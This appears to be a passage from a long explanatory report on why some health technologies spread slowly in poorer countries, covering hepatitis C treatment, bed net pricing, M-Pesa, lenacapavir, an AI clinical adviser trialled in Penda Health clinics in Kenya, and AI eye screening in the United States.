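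England's results suggest that this difficulty is not decisive. According to WHO, the number of people with hepatitis C in England fell by 62% between 2015 and 2024, and by 82% among people who inject drugs. Testing and treatment are free. Prisons test everyone who doesn't opt out, and outreach workers who have had the disease help to find patients. More than 80% of infected people have been diagnosed, and more than 80% of those have been treated. That means at least 64 in every 100 infected people have been treated, compared with about 25 in the American estimate. Reinfection is still a problem, and one in three people who inject drugs say they can't get enough clean needles.

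### The American plan

In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a national program to eliminate hepatitis C, championed by Francis Collins, a former head of the National Institutes of Health. The Cure Hepatitis C Act, its successor in Congress, would pay for tests that detect the virus itself on the spot, so that a patient could be diagnosed and given pills in one visit. That would remove the gap in which 12% of the people in the CDC study were lost. The government would also buy the drugs by subscription, paying manufacturers a fixed sum for as many courses as it needed, as Louisiana and Washington State have tried.

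A subscription suits a drug that is expensive to invent and cheap to make. Under ordinary pricing, each extra patient costs the insurer thousands of dollars, although Egypt's prices show that the pills cost well under $100 to produce. Under a subscription, the insurer pays nothing more for the next patient's pills, and the company can earn as much as before. This also answers the objection that a company would have little reason to develop such drugs if every country copied Egypt and paid $85.

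Senators Bill Cassidy, a Republican, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2025, but it had not received a hearing by July 2026, according to *House Members Introduce Bipartisan Cure Hepatitis C Act* (Highleyman, 2026). House members introduced their own version that month. Supporters expect the program to save the federal government nearly $7 billion over ten years. Roll Call's *Immigration debate, upfront costs are hurdles for hepatitis C bill* (2026) reports that lawmakers are reluctant to pay now for savings later. Insurers had the same problem. The Senate bill would also limit access for undocumented immigrants, which has cost it support in the House. The House version drops those limits, according to Treatment Action Group, an advocacy organization.

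### Has anyone repeated it?

A few countries have come close. Georgia began the first national elimination program in 2015, with drugs donated by Gilead, and has tested 89% of its adults and cut the share of people infected by 67%. Rwanda negotiated the price of treatment down to $60 and the price of screening from $30 to $1, made local governments answerable for screening targets, and had nurses lead treatment. It has screened nearly 9 million people and treated more than 61,000, and in 2026 it became the first country in sub-Saharan Africa to ask WHO to confirm that it had eliminated the disease. Pakistan has about 9 million infected people, more than any other country. In 2024 it adopted a plan to treat half of them by 2027, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

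Ghana's experience shows that free drugs do little without the rest of the health system. Egypt promised Ghana enough free pills to treat at least 50,000 patients. Ghana launched its program in 2023, trained more than 700 health workers and offered tests in churches, mosques and markets, but by mid-2025 fewer than 1,000 people had started treatment. The cure rate among those treated was above 90%.

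WHO estimates that 68 million people worldwide had hepatitis C at some point between 2015 and 2024, of whom 36% were diagnosed and 20% treated. Egypt accounts for about 4 million of the 13 million people treated. Excluding Egypt, the share treated is about 14%. New infections have fallen by only 8% since 2015, against a target of 80% by 2030.

About 11 million people diagnosed with hepatitis C are still waiting for treatment. Generic pills for all of them would cost $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion, at $55 to $100 a course. About 3 million of these patients live in Europe and the Americas, where many health systems pay far more.

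## Bed nets, mobile phones and an HIV injection: technologies that spread faster

Bed nets, mobile phones and lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, all spread quickly at some point in some of the countries where ORS and clean stoves did not. Anyone who studies only remedies that spread slowly will conclude that slow spread is normal, and will probably also misjudge its causes. For example, if every slow remedy depended on overworked clinics, they might blame the clinics even if some fast remedies depended on the same ones. Published cases also lean toward failure, because researchers have little to explain when a drug reaches everyone on time.

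### Should people pay for a bed net?

A net treated with insecticide keeps out the mosquitoes that carry malaria and kills many that land on it. Where malaria is the main cause of death among young African children, treated nets reduce child mortality from all causes by at least 20%. But nets cost about $5 to $7, more than most families could afford. In surveys from 18 African countries in WHO's 2008 malaria report, only 23% of children slept under one.

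Donors agreed to subsidize nets but disagreed about whether to make them free. Supporters of a small fee argued that it would screen out people who didn't want a net, that buyers would use what they had paid for, and that sales would build a lasting market. Supporters of free nets argued that nets also protect neighbors, by killing mosquitoes and leaving fewer infected people for them to bite. In one trial in western Kenya, households within 300 meters of villages with nets benefited as much as households in those villages.

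Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested the effect of charging for bed nets at 20 rural prenatal clinics in western Kenya. Four clinics served as a control group, and the others offered pregnant women nets at one of four randomly assigned prices, from zero to 60 cents. Even the highest price was 15 cents below what pregnant women in the area normally paid. Weeks later, staff made unannounced home visits to a sample of the women to check whether the net was hanging.

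| Price | Women who took a net | Owners using it (approximate) | All women protected (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 99% | 65% | 64% |
| $0.15 | 92% | 53% | 49% |
| $0.30 | 82% | 63% | 52% |
| $0.60 | 39% | 75% | 29% |

Charging fifteen cents deterred few women, but charging sixty cents deterred more than half. Use among owners shows no clear pattern across prices, and the differences could easily be due to chance because the team checked only 226 women. The last column is the product of the two before it.

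Cohen and Dupas report that 65% of women were protected when nets were free and 15% when they cost 60 cents. The second figure looks too low, since 39% of women bought a net at that price and most buyers used it. The calculation seems to include every woman who went without a net but only the buyers chosen for a home visit, which would lower the share. Even if the correct figure was 29%, the fee more than halved the share of women protected.

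The trial also tested whether paying for a net makes people use it more. On randomly chosen days, women who had already put their money on the counter drew an envelope that might give them a discount or a free net. Those who paid less used their nets about as much as those who paid the full price. Malaria often causes anemia, but buyers were no more anemic than other women at the clinics, so the fee did not direct nets to the women who needed them most.

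Most women who got a net hung it, so lack of interest can't explain why so few paid 60 cents. Cohen and Dupas suspect that the women were short of cash or found it hard to save, like the Nairobi households that wanted a better stove but needed credit. They also warn that Kenyans already knew about nets from years of advertising. The results may not apply to a product nobody has heard of, or to one that people try and dislike, such as the mud stoves in Orissa, which were also almost free.

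### Free nets for everyone

Mass distribution had started before the trial. In 2003, about 7% of households in western Kenya owned a treated net. In July 2006, a week-long measles vaccination campaign across the region gave a free net to every mother who brought her children. In its 2008 report, WHO estimated from the number of nets handed out that 65% of Kenyan households owned one. But a 2007 survey of families with schoolchildren in the trial area found long-lasting nets in about 30% of homes.

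WHO was already backing free distribution by 2007, so the trial can't have started the change. J-PAL's *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?*, a summary from a research network that runs such experiments, says that this trial and similar ones helped shift policy away from fees for preventive health products, and that seems fair. Researchers also estimated that a community needs at least 50% net coverage to strongly protect everyone in it, and no program that charged a fee was known to have reached that level.

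The effect of the net campaigns on malaria is harder to measure than the effect of a net in a trial. Samir Bhatt and colleagues estimated in 2015 that nets had prevented most of the malaria cases that control measures averted in Africa after 2000. They used a model fitted to surveys, because no country withheld nets from half its districts for comparison. In Nigeria, more than four in ten children under five carried malaria parasites in 2010 and about one in seven do now, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's New Malaria Plan Must Turn Progress Into Protection* (2026), but better drugs and other measures may account for some of the decline.

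The same problem affects more recent figures. allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) reports that cases fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026. The head of the national program partly credited a nationwide net distribution in 2024 and 2025. Weather or changes in reporting could also explain part of the drop.

Nets last three to five years, so a country has to keep distributing them or lose the gains, much as Egypt lost some of its progress on ORS when its campaign ended. Progress against malaria in Africa has stalled. The world had an estimated 282 million malaria cases in 2024, nine million more than the year before, and 94% of all cases were in Africa. WHO blames shrinking donor funds, inadequate coverage, biological resistance and climate change, according to allAfrica (2026).

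With less money, governments have to decide which districts go without nets. Glover and Churcher (2026), in *Heterogeneity of use, access, and retention of insecticide-treated nets*, conclude that the intensity of malaria transmission should still come first in that decision. But they warn that withdrawing nets from places where people use them most could cause larger rebounds in malaria than planners expect. A district where most people use their nets may have few cases because of them, and so look like a safe place to save money.

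### Phones that people paid for

Mobile phones spread without a campaign. According to Under Development, a blog about poor countries, fewer than one adult in fifty in much of sub-Saharan Africa ever had a landline, but mobile networks reached about half of the region's adults within two decades. Phone companies built the towers because customers would pay to make calls. One tower also serves a whole district, while landlines need a wire to each house.

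People will pay for a phone because they notice the benefit the same day. A farmer can ask about prices before walking to market, and a migrant worker can call home. A net or a vaccine prevents an illness that might never have come, so people can't tell when it has helped them. This may be why families who couldn't find 60 cents for a net bought phones costing many times more, though the first phone buyers were probably better off than the women at those Kenyan clinics.

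M-Pesa, which began in Kenya in 2007, lets people send money by phone. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, who credits it to the customer's phone account. The customer can then send it by text message to a relative, who collects cash from another agent. Before M-Pesa, people often sent money home with a bus driver or carried it themselves. The service needed no bank branches and worked on the cheapest phones.

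According to the best-known estimate, M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of the country's households, with the largest gains among the poorest and among women. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack surveyed the same households over several years. They compared families who had seen many M-Pesa agents open nearby with families who had seen few, reasoning that a nearby agent makes the service much more useful.

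Agents did not open at random, and shopkeepers may have signed up where they expected business to grow. If those places were going to get richer anyway, the estimate is too high. Comparing changes over time in the same households removes some of this bias but not all of it. The number is also small for a service that most Kenyan households came to use, but it counts only families who crossed the poverty line. It leaves out gains to families who stayed below the line or were always above it.

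Mobile internet has not spread as widely as mobile phones. Under Development reports that 13% of people in sub-Saharan Africa live beyond the reach of mobile broadband and another 60% live within reach but don't use it, which leaves about 27% who do. For the poorest fifth of the population, a basic internet-enabled device costs about 99% of a month's income. A chatbot that gives medical or farming advice can therefore reach far more people there if it works by text message than if it needs a smartphone.

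### Overlapping the steps for lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, injected under the skin every six months, is nearly 100% effective at preventing HIV infection. The older method is a daily pill, which people forget to take and clinics have trouble keeping in stock. US regulators approved the injection for prevention in June 2025.

The remaining steps for a new drug usually happen one after another, with donors waiting for approval, factories waiting for donors, and generic manufacturers waiting for patents to expire. With lenacapavir, the company and the funders did much of this work at once. Eight months before the drug was approved, Gilead, which also makes sofosbuvir, licensed six generic manufacturers to produce it royalty-free, according to ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026). In July 2025, Gilead agreed to supply enough for up to 2 million people over three years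 through the Global Fund, which finances programs against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

The US government's HIV program, PEPFAR, also committed to buying the drug. Gilead sells it to these programs at no profit, though at an undisclosed price, until the generic makers can meet demand. Gilead also applied early to African regulators. When the first shipments left, South Africa and Zambia had already approved the drug and Gilead had applied in eight other countries, according to Pharmafile's *Gilead announces first shipments of HIV prevention drug to Eswatini and Zambia*.

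Eswatini and Zambia got their first doses of lenacapavir in November 2025, five months after the American approval. The Global Fund's *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026) calls it the first new HIV prevention product to reach rich and poorer countries in the same year. By April 2026 eight African countries had introduced it, including Mozambique and Uganda, both low-income countries. By comparison, hepatitis B, Hib and pneumococcal vaccines took eight to ten years to reach any low-income country.

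Generic doses followed almost as fast. The first shipment, made by the Indian company Dr. Reddy's, arrived in Zambia on November 25, 2026, at an expected cost of $40 per person per year. The licenses cover 120 countries. Gilead gave up its monopoly in those countries before it had sold any doses for prevention, whereas Egypt had to refuse the company's patents on sofosbuvir to get cheap pills.

### From arrival to coverage

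The Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026) counted more than 11,000 people who had started on the injection by April. The total was nearly 66,000 by about July. *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), from the UN's AIDS agency, UNAIDS, gives 175,000 people in nine African countries by October. In South Africa alone, more than 55,000 people, most of them women, started on it between its launch there in June and early September.

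The Clinton group had projected more than 600,000 starts in ten countries during 2026, so the October count was under a third of that. Funders have since raised their target to 3 million people by the end of 2028. About 36,000 people started each month between July and October. Reaching the target from October's count would take about 109,000 a month, about three times as many.

The shortfall is mostly due to supply. aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* (2026) reports that nine countries had received 191,620 doses, about 14% of what they planned to give in 2026. Eswatini has reserved 10,000 doses for people due a repeat injection, so new clients cannot have them. In Mozambique, demand stayed high, but fewer people started because of shortages of both the drug and supplies for the blood test required beforehand. The main limit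 was factory output, which the generics should ease.

What happens after that is less certain, because the protection lasts only if people return for an injection every six months, and by October more than nine in ten of those who had started were not yet due for their second. Some were already protected when they started. In Malawi, over a third of the first 303 clients had switched from another long-acting injection, though about 60% were using preventive HIV drugs for the first time. International aid for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, and UNAIDS says that community groups, which often serve the people at highest risk, were among the first to lose funding.

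### Why these moved faster

| | Free bed nets | Mobile phones and M-Pesa | Lenacapavir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user notice the benefit? | Partly, in fewer bites | Yes, the same day | No |
| Who pays? | Donors and governments | Users | Mostly donors |
| What must the user do? | Hang it every night | Keep the phone charged and in credit | Take an HIV test and an injection twice a year |
| Why could suppliers count on sales? | Bulk orders for campaigns | Millions of small payments | A purchase agreement weeks after US approval |

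Ease of delivery explains little of why these technologies spread faster. Childhood vaccines require about as little effort from people as lenacapavir does and still spread slowly, while phones take daily attention and spread quickly. Making nets free was decisive because the women wanted them and couldn't pay. But free hepatitis C pills had little effect in Ghana, where price was only one of the obstacles.

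Demand and dependable payment seem to matter more. People wanted all of these products, and suppliers knew that someone would pay for them. Users paid for phones themselves, while donors had to pay for nets and lenacapavir, whose benefits are less visible and partly go to other people. Families in India can afford ORS, which costs a few cents, but neither they nor their doctors are excited by it. Subsidized gas connections had the opposite problem, because cooks like gas but many can't afford to keep buying refills.

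Looking for what three selected fast cases have in common has the same weakness as doing so with slow ones. The evidence that a committed buyer helps is stronger, because pneumococcal vaccine also spread further in countries that qualified for Gavi's money than in those that never did. Lenacapavir also benefited from existing HIV services, which no purchase agreement could have created in a few months. About 29 million people in developing countries already take HIV drugs, so clinics, nurses and testing programs were in place, and the countries that have reported on their rollouts used existing staff and services to give the injection. A new drug for a disease without such clinics could get the same early licenses and committed buyers and still reach patients much more slowly.

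## An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes, also started in clinics that were ready for it. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, already had electronic records, regular audits of its care and staff used to on-screen prompts. If a language model can improve everyday medical care in a lower-income country, it would probably do so at Penda.

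Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Poor care also kills people who reach a clinic. About 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had seen a health worker.

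### From a button to a traffic light

Starting in 2019, Penda's electronic record used fixed decision trees, without AI, to remind staff what to do for some common conditions. Together with other quality efforts, these reminders raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to more than 90% within a year, but they covered few of the problems patients bring. In February 2024 Penda added a language model that officers could consult by clicking a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

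Penda's next version, built in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the patient's history or the list of medicines, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The model's instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines and the illnesses common in Nairobi. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

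Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

### Fewer errors, once staff acted on the alerts

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from January 30 to April 18, 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compares 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, checked the records of 5,666 visits for errors. From March onward, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

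The study also reports one treatment error avoided for about every 14 visits, or 7 in every 100. If 7 points is a 13% reduction, the physicians must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it. But when two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

Before March the tool had achieved much less. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the group with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and for comparison ran the tool in the other group but hid its alerts from officers. At the start the share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts made almost no difference to what they did.

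Penda then sent staff to watch officers at work. The software slowed down when many people used it at once, so its advice often came too late. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. A respected colleague at each clinic showed others how to use the tool. Each officer with the tool also received a personal score for unresolved red alerts and a ranking against colleagues, which surprised many of them.

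The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed near 40% among the rest. Faster software and the coaching came at about the same time, so the study can't show how much each contributed. The officers who ignored the most alerts did not improve and may have lost interest in the tool.

Officers also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group that had it and hardly changed in the other group. But visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

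There are reasons to be careful with the error figures. OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of the authors, and selected the physicians on the panel, who judged only the written record. By the end, officers with the tool were writing notes about a fifth longer, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and about six in ten patients did not answer.

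### The randomized trial

Four days after that rollout ended, researchers began a trial with patients' health as the main outcome. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

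The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which officers had the tool.

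Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77. Because failures were rare, this means the risk of failure was about 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial is compatible with a large reduction in failures, no change or a slight increase.

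The raw figures are unfavorable to the tool, but the adjusted figure is favorable. This can happen because the two groups had different mixes of patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the others. If patients at some clinics do worse whoever treats them, the group with a larger share of those patients will look worse. The table shows this effect with invented numbers.

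| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where patients do badly | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic where patients do well | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

In this example the tool reduces failures at both clinics, but it looks harmful in the combined total because most of its patients were at the worse clinic. The trial's adjustment in effect compares officers within the same clinic, and it also accounts for officers whose patients do unusually well or badly.

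The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to little data, with fewer than two failures per officer on average. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

### Why it would take so many patients

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which needed about 9,000 patients. The adjusted result suggests a drop of about 5 failures per 1,000 patients instead of 10. Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many patients, or roughly 36,000, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

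Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial and chief AI officer at PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored it, gave a higher number. He said detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). His figure probably refers to hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer than treatment failures. The trial recorded only 17 of these events in the group without the tool and 14 in the group with it. Agweyu and colleagues give a similar figure for them, more than 100,000, and a standard calculation for a 23% drop gives about 140,000 patients even before allowing for differences between officers.

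Enrolling 139,000 patients at the pace of the original trial would take more than three years. The team and its partners decided against extending the trial because of the cost and work. The model being tested would also have been out of date by the end of a longer trial.

### Better notes for four cents

The trial did find improvements in the written record. The panel read 2,000 records and rated those by officers with the tool higher on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The odds of a better rating were about 70% higher on each. Model fees averaged $0.04 per patient.

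Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with the tool. That more than covered those fees, but not necessarily the cost of the software, support and training. Officers with the tool did not prescribe antibiotics less often to feverish patients, so they may have chosen cheaper ones. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

It is less clear that better records meant better care. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may partly have been grading the model's writing. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues point out in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026) that reviewers who see only the record can't know what the health worker missed or left out.

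Their own study of clinics in Nigeria used physicians on site and laboratory tests instead. On average, AI assistance did not significantly improve how well health workers' diagnoses matched the physicians', how often the workers detected the conditions tested for, or the physicians' opinion of the care. The workers were only slightly more likely to follow advice that agreed with the physician than advice that did not. If they couldn't tell good advice from bad, encouraging them to follow more of it would have helped only to the extent that the advice was good. The paper concludes that such tools are not yet a public health priority in poorer countries.

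### What officers did with a red alert

The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and in 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

In at least 484 of the choices the panel judged unjustified, the officer had followed at least some of the advice, because there were only 232 outright refusals in total. An officer might, for example, add a missing detail to the notes but leave the prescription unchanged, which would also help explain why the notes improved more than the patients did.

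Officers could disregard the alerts for reasons other than ignorance, just as many Indian providers don't give ORS even though most know they should. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR that the advice is helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Others complained in Penda's survey that the tool turned red over injections they had already justified in the notes.

Patients' wishes may matter too. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who got only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9% of those who got inappropriate ones. The comparison was not planned in advance, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that an officer who follows the tool's advice and withholds an antibiotic risks losing a customer.

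With high blood pressure and diabetes, for example, the advice changed little after the first step. Both diseases often cause no symptoms for years, so a visit for a cough is a chance to find them.

| Step | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 adults (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 adults (4.7%) |
| Started treatment for it | 36 of 153 (23.5%) | 23 of 132 (17.4%) |
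| Classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) |
| Tested for diabetes, of those at risk | 92 of 1,578 (5.8%) | 74 of 1,447 (5.1%) |
| Started treatment, of those diagnosed | 25 of 33 (76%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |

Officers with the tool did no better at any step. They classed slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes, possibly because the tool had identified some as already having the disease. Only about one in twenty at-risk patients got a test. Three-quarters of the patients whom officers diagnosed with diabetes started treatment, so by far the largest drop-off came between being classed as at risk and being tested.

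The trial did not record why so few patients had the test. Some who came in with a fever may not have wanted to pay for it, and in the 2025 study patients paid cash for nearly half of visits. An officer might also reasonably want a second blood pressure reading before starting someone on pills for life. A better warning would do little about the cost of the test or the need for a second reading.

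### A small benefit, or the wrong bottleneck?

The tool may help patients, but by too little for a trial of 9,700 to detect. The adjusted estimate and the 2025 phone calls both lean toward a benefit. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that most patients in primary care have illnesses that get better by themselves. Only 2% of treatments failed, so even a perfect adviser could prevent only 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

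Some of the benefit may also come after the 14 days. Njeri described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold until a yellow signal prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. Finding the defect may matter a great deal to the boy, but it probably would not have changed his condition two weeks later.

A small benefit could still be worth paying for. The model fees are $40 per 1,000 patients, so if the tool prevents 5 failures per 1,000 patients, the fees come to $8 for each failure prevented. Coaching, software and officers' time would add to that, perhaps by a lot.

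The other reading is that a lack of advice was not the main thing limiting care. The tool did not improve antibiotic prescribing for fever, the use of malaria drugs, the detection of malnutrition or the treatment of the two chronic diseases. These groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest gains. But a modest gain in diabetes testing would still have left most at-risk patients untested, since about 95% went untested with or without the tool.

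Both readings are probably right for different patients. For an acute illness that the officer can treat on the spot, advice may prevent a few failures. For a chronic disease, the patient also has to accept a test, come back and keep paying for medicine, and the evidence on those steps fairly strongly favors the second reading.

The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. Agweyu and colleagues deliberately added no incentives to follow the advice, so the result reflects ordinary use, not the coached use of March and April. Penda's care was already better than most, which left less to improve. Some officers in the comparison group may also have used the tool during the earlier rollout and kept habits they learned from it, narrowing the gap between the groups.

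### What a stronger model would change

GPT-4o was an older model by the time the trial's results came out, and OpenAI has since released several better generations. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) said that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor." OpenAI sells the model and has an interest in locating the problem elsewhere, but the red alerts mostly support the claim. Perfect advice from the model would have improved at most 8% of its red alerts, while officers fully followed only a fifth of the alerts.

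The tool can also miss problems. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where the tool's last signal on treatment was green. Some of those were probably matters of opinion, since the physicians often disagreed. But in three reported safety incidents the tool failed to suggest a safer course, including one where an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. A stronger model would probably catch more of these problems.

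Fewer needless alerts might also make officers trust the rest. The gain would depend on speed, since Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly because models that reason for longer answered too late to be useful. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compared models with clinicians on written Kenyan cases and found the models' answers more accurate and safer. OpenAI's o3 was slightly ahead of the other models on most measures, but the differences between models were small enough to be due to chance. A wider lead over clinicians on written cases would not by itself get a patient tested for diabetes.

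A stronger model could do more if it were used for a different job. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that AI could talk to patients directly, or draft the notes so that officers have time for more patients. The Penda studies tested neither use.

### A thousand clinics by 2028

The Gates Foundation, which paid for the trial, is already helping to spread such tools. In January 2026, five months before the trial was published, the foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a plan to bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. The $50 million behind it is a mix of funding, technology and technical support, according to Fortune (2026). The project is due to start in Rwanda and then expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026).

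Horizon 1000's budget is about $50,000 per clinic. Penda's clinics average about 25,000 visits a year, so model fees of four cents a visit would come to around $1,000 a year. If Horizon 1000 pays similar prices, most of its money could go to records systems, internet connections and the kind of coaching Penda's staff needed before they acted on the alerts. Many public clinics have none of the systems Penda had built since 2017.

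Progress toward the 1,000 clinics is hard to judge. When Bill Gates visited Rwanda in July 2026, a Kigali newspaper's list of the projects he funds there still described the clinics as a plan that would begin with a pilot, and did not include the number of clinics reached, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

The Kenyan surgeon Nicholas Okumu warned against celebrating too early in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026). He also told NPR that oversight must continue after approval because approved AI can still cause harm. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult fell outside its responsibilities, so the researchers, ethics committees and Penda itself were responsible for safety checks during the trial.

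Horizon 1000 began about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). In September 2026 the Gates Foundation promised at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that efficiency gains from AI could not make up for the billions that governments had cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

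## AI eye screening and AI monsoon forecasts: from trial to routine use

AI Consult relied on electronic records and coaching that most clinics in poorer countries don't have. Software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease also needs a clinic, a special camera and a specialist who can treat any disease it finds. An AI monsoon forecast needs only a phone that can receive a text message. American regulators authorized the eye software in 2018 and India began sending AI forecasts on a large scale in 2025, yet the forecasts have reached far more people.

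### An eye exam without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, affects about a third of people with diabetes and is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Treatment can prevent most of the blindness if it starts early, often before the patient notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes should have their eyes examined every year. More than half don't, even in rich countries, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, partly because convenient and affordable exams are hard to get.

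In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy. It was the first AI in any branch of medicine that could give a diagnostic result without a doctor checking it. Clinic staff photograph the retinas, and the software reports whether the patient should see an eye doctor. In the main trial of 900 patients, the software flagged 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

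Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 patients screened have disease that needs a specialist. The software would catch about 87 of them and also refer about 84 patients who don't need to go. That is a good result for a quick test in a family doctor's office, but about half of the referrals would be unnecessary.

### How often American clinics use it

American clinics have had a billing code for AI eye exams since January 2021, so researchers can count the exams. Sylvia (2024), in *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes*, describes a study in which researchers searched the records of more than 107 million patients for the code and found that adoption was slow. According to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had an AI screening between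 2019 and 2023.

The true share of Americans with diabetes who have had an AI eye exam is probably far below 5%. About 40 million Americans have diabetes, so 5% would be 2 million people. A separate count in a large insurance claims database found only about 15,000 claims for AI eye exams up to mid-2023. Even if that count missed nine exams in ten, fewer than one in 200 people with diabetes would have had one. The 5% figure may include photographs that human specialists read.

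The maker of IDx-DR reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the software. If each screened one patient per working day, they would do about 250,000 exams a year. Some clinics probably joined after the claims data end, but it also seems likely that many rarely use the software. Counting installations can mislead in the same way as counting gas connections in India.

Low payment was an early obstacle. Medicare at first let its regional contractors set the price. Those covering Florida and 11 other states paid $54.51 an exam, while the one for Kentucky and Ohio paid less, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*. Medicare later set a national rate, which Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, welcomed as historic. Uptake was still low in 2023, so uncertainty about the price can't have been the only problem.

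The amount may still matter. A clinic that screened one patient per working day at $54.51 each would collect about $13,600 a year, which has to cover the camera, software and staff time. A small practice with fewer diabetic patients would collect less but need the same camera.

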